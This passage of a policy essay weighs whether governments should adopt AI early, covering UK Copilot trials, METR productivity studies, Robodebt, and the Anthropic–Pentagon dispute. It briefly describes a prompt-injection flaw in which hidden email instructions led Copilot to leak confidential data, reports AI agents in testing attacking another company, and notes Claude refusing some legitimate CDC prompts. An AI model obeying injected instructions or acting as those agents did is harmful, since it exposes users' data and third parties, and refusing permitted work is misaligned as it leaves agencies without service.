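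Changes to how organisations work are rarer. McGraw (2026), writing for an association of public-sector personnel managers, quotes an analysis of why individual gains from AI have not led to similar gains for organisations. The analysis suggests that many organisations have not yet redesigned jobs and procedures around AI. The federal inventories are consistent with this. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses whose stage agencies reported were pilots or had not yet started.

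What officials learn probably depends on how often they use AI and what they use it for. An official who drafts with AI every day sees more of its failures than one who asks for a single summary a month. But only an agency that relies on AI for real decisions has to work out who checks the results and who answers for a mistake.

### What the British trials found

The cross-government Copilot trial is the largest of the British studies. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day, choosing among ranges from under five minutes to over an hour. The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range, except the highest, which it counted as 60 minutes. It calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which would come to about 13 working days a year.

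In June 2025 a minister told Parliament that the trial had used a "robust methodology", according to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). That description was too generous, because the trial had no comparison group and the time savings were users' own estimates. Survey respondents were also probably keener than average. Only 2% said they had not used Copilot at all, although about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month.

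The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by surveying 2,535 staff without licences as well as 1,716 with them, and by adjusting for differences in grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But it also estimated a saving of 26 minutes on searching for information alone, so the 19 minutes appears to be an average per task, not a daily total. The gap between 19 minutes and the earlier estimate of 26 is therefore not evidence that the better method reduced the saving.

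The department acknowledges the remaining weaknesses. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and these users may have differed from other staff in ways the survey missed. The department also collected no data before the trial began, and all the savings were again self-reported.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked more closely at individual tasks. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. Three hundred of these users returned diaries of a week's use. The department's analysts then adjusted the reported time savings to account for output that people threw away and tasks they did only because they had Copilot. For data analysis, this reduced the average saving from 2 hours per task to 0.6. For image generation, a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss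 of half an hour.

The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks, and scored their work out of five:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
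| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than people working without AI. They also made slides faster, but the slides were much less accurate. They analysed data more slowly and less accurately. With only 11 participants, differences in personal skill could explain any of these results.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, though this was not one of its main questions. This does not directly contradict the more positive reports, because someone can finish an email sooner without the department getting more done. The three studies are not independent, since both departments took part in the cross-government trial.

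### Do users become better judges of AI?

The trials give some evidence that officials learn by using AI. Non-users at the Department for Business and Trade knew little about what Copilot could do or how it might help in their jobs. One asked whether it was "running in the background" and picking up everything they wrote. Users generally knew that Copilot could invent facts. Staff in legal and policy jobs had also found that it suited simple tasks better than work in which every word matters.

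Staff seem to learn more from experimenting than from courses. At the same department, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, while formal training made little difference. The Department for Work and Pensions found that most of its users had learned by trial and error, from online material or from colleagues.

Officials' satisfaction with an AI tool is a poor measure of how well they judge its output. At the Department for Work and Pensions, half of Copilot users said they had been extremely interested in getting a licence, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. Their interest may have grown because they discovered Copilot's value or because they overlooked its mistakes.

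The Business and Trade diaries give some reason to worry about overlooked mistakes. When asked whether Copilot had ever presented false or misleading information as fact, 43% of respondents said no, 22% said yes, and most of the others were unsure or did not answer. Some who said no may have used Copilot only for tasks in which it rarely invents anything, such as changing the tone of an email. Others may have received false information and believed it, and the department could not tell the two groups apart.

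Users reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the users whom the department observed were slower and less accurate at it than non-users. The observed group was tiny, but the result suggests that people can use a tool regularly and still be wrong about whether it helps them.

None of the three studies tested officials' judgment of AI before and after they used it. Such a test would be the most direct evidence that officials learn about AI by using it, and without one the claim remains a reasonable guess.

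### What experienced developers got wrong

The best available test of such judgment comes from programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For almost every task, METR decided at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI.

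Before they began, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Working with AI had therefore moved the developers' estimate by four percentage points, when it had been wrong by 43. They had worked an average of about 31 hours each, over half of it on tasks where they could use AI. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement in developers' speed during their first 30 to 50 hours with the main AI tool.

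The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They understood their own work but misjudged how AI affected it. One likely reason is that people don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they can't compare the times. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

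British officials faced the same difficulty when they estimated in diaries how long a task would have taken without Copilot. Their estimates may have been accurate, but this difficulty is a good reason not to rely on them without timing the work.

The trial offers a little evidence that experience helps people forecast AI's effects. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read about the trial but did not take part predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively. The developers' first forecast was also wrong, but less so. This may be because they had used AI before, or because they knew their projects.

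Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the slowdown applies in other settings, since AI has less to offer people who already know a large, complicated project well. Later AI tools are also better. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February. Ten developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero.

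METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks rather than risk doing them unaided. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. The missing people and tasks were probably those AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger.

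This update weakens the claim that AI slows experienced developers down, but it does not show that their judgment has improved. In 2025, the returning developers believed that AI made them 20% faster, which is close to METR's latest estimate for them. If both figures are right, the tools have improved enough to make that old belief roughly true.

In May, METR (2026) also published a survey of technical workers, which covered 349 people according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast, while METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the extra value AI added to their work. METR suspects its staff gave lower estimates because they know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. If so, seeing measured results improves people's judgment more than use alone does. But nobody timed these workers, so METR's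 staff may have been too cautious.

### Do the lessons last?

Even an official who judges Copilot correctly may learn little about transformative AI. Using it to write better emails teaches them almost nothing about a thousand agents that coordinate an attack on another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Office assistants usually wait for a request and produce a draft, while the more worrying systems work for hours, use other software and make decisions that nobody reviews until later.

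Government trials also tend to use ordinary tools, and their results take a long time to come out. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that people who use AI daily are more likely to pay for the best models instead of relying on the basic assistant that comes with their email account. The Department for Work and Pensions published its evaluation ten months after its trial ended. By then, the best models were far more capable than those available during the trial.

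Outdated experience with AI can therefore be worse than no experience. An official who watched Copilot fail at spreadsheets in 2024 might confidently tell a minister in 2026 that AI can't analyse data, while an official who had never used AI would know to ask.

Agencies are more likely than individuals to learn lessons that last. Whatever model an agency uses, it has to decide which data the model may read, who approves its use and who is responsible when it is wrong. The agency also has to comply with rules written for older software. Brookings notes that federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, and that permission to collect feedback from the public can take six to nine months. An agency that discovers such delays while adopting a simple chatbot can ask for better rules before it urgently needs a more powerful system.

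But that experience may end up outside the government. Contractors helped build 72% of the federal uses of AI that are fully in operation and whose developer is known. Their engineers learn how the systems fail, while officials may learn mainly how to manage a contract. Agencies also seem to neglect the hardest part of supervision. Brookings found that more than 85% of the "high-impact" uses in operation, which influence decisions on matters such as law enforcement or health care, lacked some of the required information about how agencies control their risks.

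Vaintrob's argument is therefore stronger for institutions than for individual officials' judgment, and stronger for agencies that run some of their own systems than for those that buy everything ready-made.

### What kind of use would teach more?

Officials would learn more if they could compare their beliefs with results. A department could adapt METR's first trial by having staff predict how long a task would take with and without AI. A coin toss would then decide whether they used it, and someone who did not know whether AI had been used would score the work. Each official would see the results, so the trial would also serve as training.

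Such a trial would need many more tasks than METR's, whose 246 tasks gave a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. With 2,000 tasks, a department could expect an interval of about 13 points, if its tasks varied about as much as METR's and enough different people took part.

Staff could also practise finding mistakes. If a trainer adds ten false statements to a set of AI summaries and an official finds six, the official learns that they can miss many errors even when checking for them, which a satisfaction survey would not measure.

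A department could learn how fast AI is changing by giving the same 30 real tasks, with anything confidential removed, to each new frontier model. Officials would write down their predictions before seeing the results. If they had said in spring that no model could reconcile two sets of accounts and one did so in autumn, they would have a reason to doubt their other beliefs about what AI cannot do. The tasks would have to stay private, like Scale AI's chemistry questions.

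Supervising agents takes a different kind of practice. Staff could give an agent a copy of an old purchasing file and let it negotiate with invented suppliers for a day, in one of the closed test environments Vaintrob recommends. They would have to set its limits, read its records and decide when to stop it. These skills are closer to those officials would need in a crisis, although a simulated office would leave out much of what can go wrong in a real one.

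The people who would make decisions in an emergency should take part too. Brookings found that some senior officials do not understand AI or have no time to learn about it, and recommends training suited to each role. Spending an afternoon supervising an AI agent might help a minister ask a specialist better questions, though it would not make the minister an expert.

Departments that want to measure the effect of AI should start before all their staff have it. The Department for Business and Trade chose some of its licence holders at random, but did not compare them with similar staff who had no licence. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, so it would now struggle to find people who have never used AI at work. People who are used to AI may not agree to give it up, even for an experiment, as METR found with its developers.

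## When would a government regret adopting AI?

Officials who come to depend on an AI assistant may struggle when it fails. This is one reason adoption is less clearly "no-regret" than tracking or rehearsing. A government can stop running crisis games at any time and lose little. But if an agency uses AI to decide claims, stopping may disrupt the service, and the AI's mistakes can hurt people even if transformative AI never comes.

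### Lost skills and misplaced trust

People lose skills when a machine does the work they used to practise. Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

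Government work could suffer in the same way. A recruit who has only ever approved an AI system's answers has less to compare them with than a caseworker who has decided thousands of claims, and so may not notice when one looks odd. The recruit also could not easily take over if the system failed.

Even skilled staff may stop checking a system that is usually right. Suppose an assistant summarises 100 files and makes a serious mistake in two of them. An official who checks 30 summaries has about an even chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

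### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm automated decisions can do when officials do not check them. It used a simple calculation, not modern AI. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to look for people who had received too much in welfare benefits:

1. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly across the fortnights in which the person was supposed to have worked, often all 26 in the year.
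3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, each fortnight.
4. If the figures did not match, Centrelink asked the person to explain. If they did not provide enough evidence, it could use the average to calculate a debt.

The second step was the main flaw, because entitlement to benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income.

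Staff used to investigate such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Automation removed most of that work and left recipients to find payslips that were sometimes years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Officials had several chances to stop. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against it in individual cases. The government kept going until November 2019, when it conceded in court that one such debt was invalid. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that.

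The government could refund the money, but it could not undo all the harm. Families told a royal commission that the debts had contributed to suicides. In 2023 the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt also counts against the argument that governments learn by using technology. It ran for more than four years, and the people in charge did not act on what lawyers, tribunals and recipients told them. A modern AI model might have avoided the averaging error, but it could make other errors that are harder to find.

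### New ways in for attackers

An AI assistant that reads an official's email can also read emails that attackers send to that official. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or message, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user.

In June 2025 security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant used in the British trials. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. If the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot might find the email and leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Agencies can reduce the danger by limiting what an assistant can read and send, but these limits also make it less useful.

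### Dependence on a supplier

A supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse certain work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and the agency fixed the problem together, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even a short delay from such refusals could matter during an outbreak.

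The same order is the best public record of a much larger dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

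The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.
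- **28 February:** The United States and Israel attacked Iran.
- **3–5 March:** Hegseth made the designation formal, and the department's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in California and Washington.
- **27 August:** Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California.
- **25 September:** A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.
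- **5 October:** A Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The two courts applied different laws. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in a law about sabotage by adversaries. But she noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

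The Washington court held that the law before it did not require a bad motive (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could provide updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News report).

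The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the request.

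### What it took to leave

The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude, 39 days longer than Hegseth had allowed. People familiar with the work said staff were still using it for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran in the week before the announcement, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude was part of Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC the delay showed such tools were "not just plug and play".

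Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that replacing Anthropic's models at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Palantir sells the ability to switch between models. The replacements he named include models from xAI, OpenAI and Google (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). The Pentagon has therefore reduced its dependence on one model, but it still depends on Palantir's platform.

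Civilian agencies had less time. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the shared federal platform. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon cut off access too. These agencies were not part of the contract dispute. An agency can therefore lose a supplier because of its own government's decision, even if it has no dispute with the supplier itself.

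### Who gains power?

The Pentagon had a legitimate concern. One of its senior officials claimed that Anthropic had wanted the department to call in real time to request exceptions to the company's limits, and few people would want an officer to have to do that in the middle of an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

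But removing a supplier's limits transfers power to the officials who run the system. Mass surveillance once needed many analysts, some of whom might have refused or told a journalist. With AI, a few people could do much of that work. A defence secretary may therefore regret accepting a supplier's restrictions, while citizens may regret losing them. Legislators are better placed than a company or a department to decide which uses to forbid, but until they do, companies and officials will keep setting the limits.

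### Objections to adopting early

Readers of Forethought's essay arguing for early adoption raised several of these problems. One objected that a government dependent on AI would be reluctant to restrict it. He suggested that officials would find it hard to ban Microsoft Office if it turned out to be dangerous, because they use it for everything. Vaintrob shared the worry, but thought companies would have even more influence over a government that had no expertise of its own or only one supplier. Another reader thought officials who used a product would understand its dangers better.

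The Pentagon dispute gives some support to both sides. Dependence on Anthropic did not stop the government from blacklisting the company, but it slowed the department's move away from it. The case does not show what would happen if a government wanted to restrict AI in general, because the Pentagon could turn to other AI companies.

The first reader also feared that government contracts would speed up AI development by giving companies more revenue. Vaintrob replied that private customers and investors matter far more. She was more sympathetic to his point that governments often act against their citizens, so making them more capable is not always good. She still considered making them more capable better than having almost no public oversight of AI.

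The same reader pointed out that the essay gave no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than rapid adoption. Vaintrob said she was fairly confident that it was, but added no evidence. Robodebt suggests that the pace matters less than whether anyone acts on early warnings, because a slow rollout gives officials time to notice mistakes but does not make them respond.

### Keeping a way back

An agency can adopt AI in ways that make it easier to change course. Six safeguards would have helped in at least one of the two cases:

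- **A small pilot with a stated question.** An agency might ask whether a tool reduces errors in housing claims over three months, and agree in advance to stop if it does not. A Robodebt pilot that checked 500 averaged debts against payslips would have revealed the flaw.
- **More than one supplier.** The second supplier has to be ready before the agency needs it. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for top-secret work, three times as long as it allowed for replacing the company.
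- **Exit terms.** The contract should state which uses it excludes, how long service continues after a dispute, and who keeps the data. Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition, although the company had repeatedly offered to do so.
- **Logs.** The agency should record what the system received, what it produced, which version it was and who approved the result. Otherwise it may not be able to find the people it has harmed.
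- **Human decision-makers for high-stakes uses.** They need enough time to examine a case and the authority to reject the machine's answer. An agency can test them with planted mistakes.
- **A working manual fallback.** Staff could switch the system off for a day every few months and do the work by hand. This would keep their skills up and show how many people the agency needs in an emergency.

These safeguards use up some of the money and time that AI is supposed to save. An agency that needs those savings to balance its budget will be tempted to cut the spare staff first, and then it will no longer be able to go back to working without AI.

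### What the rules require

An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels, partly by how long-lasting and reversible their effects are.

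| Safeguard | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and pilots | Agencies test high-impact AI before use, but may exempt small, time-limited pilots from the minimum practices | Departments test systems and publish an impact assessment |
| Suppliers and exit | A companion memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor | Departments keep the right to examine and test proprietary systems |
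| Records | Agencies monitor performance and publish lists of uses | Departments document the system's decisions |
| Human decisions | Agencies provide suitable human oversight | A person makes the final decision at the two highest levels |
| Fallback | Agencies include a fail-safe where practicable | Departments make backup plans at the two highest levels |

The Canadian rules are stricter than the American ones about who makes the most serious decisions. They also cover a wider range of technology, including systems that follow fixed rules. The American memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a calculation like Robodebt's. The Canadian directive would apply, and the calculation's lasting effects could place it at a level where a person has to make the final decision.

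Written rules are only useful if agencies follow them. American agencies can waive individual practices, and Brookings found that they often leave out required information about risk controls. The American memorandum also exempts national security systems, so it would not have governed Claude's use in Maven. Canada's directive applies to administrative decisions about people and businesses, not to choosing military targets.

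### Sorting four uses

Someone considering a particular use of AI can ask how much officials would learn from it and what harm would remain if they switched it off.

| Use | How much officials learn | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A little: staff see invented facts and poor arguments, but not how agents behave | Easy, if someone checks the draft before sending it |
| Fraud detection | A lot, if investigators check both flagged cases and a random sample of the rest | Moderately hard: the agency can drop a case, but the suspect may already have lost income |
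| Benefit decisions | A lot, if staff review decisions and act on appeals | Hard: back payments do not reverse an eviction or an illness |
| Military targeting | Uncertain, because secrecy and the confusion of war can hide mistakes | Impossible once someone has died |

Drafting is the best place to start. An agency can learn more from using AI to detect fraud, but only if people investigate before they punish. Suppose 1% of a million claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of the fraud while flagging 5% of honest claims. It flags 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims are honest. An agency that automatically stopped payments on flagged claims would mostly harm innocent people.

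For benefit decisions, an agency can learn much of what it would from live use, without the harm, by running AI on closed cases and comparing its answers with those of experienced staff. It could then let the system recommend decisions in a small number of live cases, with a person deciding each one. If staff accept nearly every recommendation, including mistakes planted to test them, the agency should stop there.

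Military targeting is the hardest use to defend as preparation. According to Clubic, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and now takes one person four hours. That leaves the planner about 14 seconds per strike, which may be too little time to check much, although other people may review the targets before or afterwards.

Clubic also describes a Bloomberg report that military staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI in an American strike that killed at least 123 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Sankar disputes this and thinks human error is likely, but relying too heavily on a machine is also a human error. In October, more than seven months after the war began, he was still waiting for the final report on the strike. Officers can learn what such systems get wrong by testing them on records of past operations and comparing their answers with what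 investigators later found.

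## Are these measures cheap, and are they enough?

Supporters of preparedness usually call the whole package cheap, and published cost figures support this for tracking and rehearsing, but much less for adoption. The safeguards that let a government stop using AI also cost money, and they compete for funding with testing laboratories and crisis planning.

### What the testing bodies cost

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to ABC News. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30. The institute, founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, wants Congress to give CAISI $50–100 million a year. Negele and colleagues give funding figures for the British body and the European Commission's AI Office, and estimate the British body's staff.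 The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office employed more than 125 people.

| Body | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | 20–30 |
| UK AISI | £100 million at first, with £240 million more pledged in 2025 | At least 300, including AI policy teams elsewhere in its department |
| EU AI Office | €46 million at first | More than 125 |

The British sums are multi-year commitments, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. The EU's €46 million comes to about ten cents per resident.

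The White House has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut the budget of NIST, the institute that houses CAISI, from $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress had added. CAISI could therefore gain staff while other NIST laboratories lose them.

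Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a House bill Obernolte co-wrote would set aside $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. Bills like this normally authorise spending without providing the money, so Congress would still have to appropriate it. The $100 million is less than the $175 million that House appropriators kept for a NIST programme advising small manufacturers.

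More money for CAISI has support well beyond people who expect AGI soon. OpenAI has asked for it, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

### What an exercise costs

Most of the cost of an exercise is people's time. A two-hour RAND game with 13 players takes 26 person-hours, or $5,200 at $200 an hour. Having two analysts spend a month designing the scenario would add about $64,000, which a team could spread over several games.

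Exercise Cygnus was much larger. If its 950 participants each spent three eight-hour days on it, their time came to 22,800 hours, or about £1.1 million at £50 an hour. The hourly rates are assumptions, but even at double the rate, Cygnus would have cost less than a third of CAISI's annual budget.

### Experts and attention are scarcer than money

The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. With bonuses, most employees could earn no more than $250,600, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. Thirty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, excluding computing time, which is more than CAISI's whole budget.

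Governments can make exceptions to their pay and hiring rules. The US personnel office can lift the pay ceiling for critical posts. UK AISI was exempt from normal civil service rules on hiring and pay, and assembled a team of leading researchers within three months. The EU AI Office has less freedom over both, which slows its recruitment of technical staff.

Some people will accept lower pay for interesting public work. The US Tech Force, which recruits 1,000 technical staff at a time to work in federal agencies for one or two years, attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But an expression of interest does not show that someone can test a frontier model, and industry experts may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies to join.

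The institute also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This would give the government more people to choose from, but it would need strict rules to stop engineers from testing models made by their employer or its rivals. Some of the best candidates for government jobs already do safety work inside AI companies, and hiring them away from that work would be a loss that no budget shows.

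Senior officials' attention is limited too. The White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 15 tasks, from testing Chinese models to helping organise a hackathon, and it has about two people for each. The head of NIST is also the centre's acting director. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Kratsios and the national cyber director had been invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. All three already have demanding jobs, and a larger budget would not give them more time to read test results or follow up on crisis exercises.

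Adoption can cost far more than tracking and rehearsing. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025. One of its officials called this a huge increase for the Defense Department's classified networks. The America First Policy Institute wants data centres for classified work with the computing power of at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months. A cluster that size costs billions of dollars, and a government could regret buying it if demand for AI fell, whatever its military value.

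### What can a government without frontier companies do?

Most governments have no leading AI company to inspect. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are 6–12 months behind the frontier, according to Negele and colleagues. In 2024 it produced three notable models, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Europe's count excludes Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain but has an American owner.

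Expertise gives such a government something to offer AI companies, which have more reason to cooperate with testers who can find faults they missed. Negele and colleagues plausibly attribute Britain's early access to American models partly to the knowledge its government built up at UK AISI and elsewhere. But Britain is also a close American ally and home to much of DeepMind's staff, so another country that set up a copy of UK AISI might not get the same access.

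Continental Europe has moved more slowly. France combined several existing bodies into a national institute for AI evaluation and security, but critics say it lacks a stable budget and could suffer from rivalry between its members. Germany has AI units in many ministries but no equivalent institute. The EU AI Office has strong legal powers over companies, but its mandate excludes defence and national security, which remain the job of member states. A warning about an AI-designed weapon could therefore pass through several institutions before anyone acted on it.

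Negele and colleagues think Europe could improve its awareness more easily than its computing power or supply of capital, because the experts exist and governments mainly lack the will to hire them. But they also describe inflexible pay, which suggests that being willing to hire is not enough.

Negele and colleagues' main proposal is for the president of the European Commission to commission an AGI Preparedness Report. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. They want a lead author with high political standing and technical credibility, a small team of experts and the freedom to reach independent conclusions.

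The model for an AGI report is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, got the attention of heads of government, but after a year the EU had fully carried out only 43 of his 383 recommendations, according to the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank. An AGI report would be cheap, but it would be of little use unless someone had the authority and money to act on it.

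A country that is behind in AI development can still limit the damage AI does at home. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should judge their success by AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country starts using AI now and gains 10 units a year but loses five a year to accidents. Another starts three years later, gains the same 10 a year and loses only two. Eight years after the first country starts, both have a net gain of 40, and the second is ahead from then on.

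The numbers are invented and leave out two problems. If leading models help their developers build better ones, the first country's gains could grow every year and the second might never catch up. Accidents can also spread across borders, as computer worms do, so a careful country may be harmed by a careless one. Jackson's argument still gives governments outside the United States and China a reason to prepare, even if they don't own a frontier company.

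### What if AI is a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view of AI behind much AGI planning. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products that use them, and people adopting those products. Adoption takes longest, because organisations have to change how they work and people are rightly careful where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a model may pass a medical exam years before hospitals reorganise to use it.

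If this is right, governments have more time than AGI planners think. Money and attention spent preparing for runaway superintelligence could leave less for addressing present harms, such as unfair automated decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to keeping powerful models in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and one failure could affect everyone.

They still support many of the steps that AGI planners want, including early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise in government. They also want defenders, such as software developers guarding against cyberattacks, to adopt AI. They hope that people with very different expectations of AI can agree on such measures. Their reasoning would presumably also support an exercise about an AI-assisted attack on banks,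 but less so one about rogue agents seizing the world's factories.

The disagreement is greater over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition, including through the open release of models, and to spread oversight among several regulators. They acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A planner who expects such a system would regret adopting these policies, but Narayanan and Kapoor would regret the restrictions that the planner would choose instead.

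The large share of federal AI projects still at or before the pilot stage supports their view of adoption. But slow adoption offers limited protection against accidents during development. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to use them.

### Does monitoring lead to control?

People who oppose AI regulation have reason to be wary of even a small testing office. It has a list of companies, a threshold for adding more and staff who want their work to matter. A later government could make voluntary reports compulsory, then make a model's release depend on them. Each step would look small because the previous one had already put in place what it needed.

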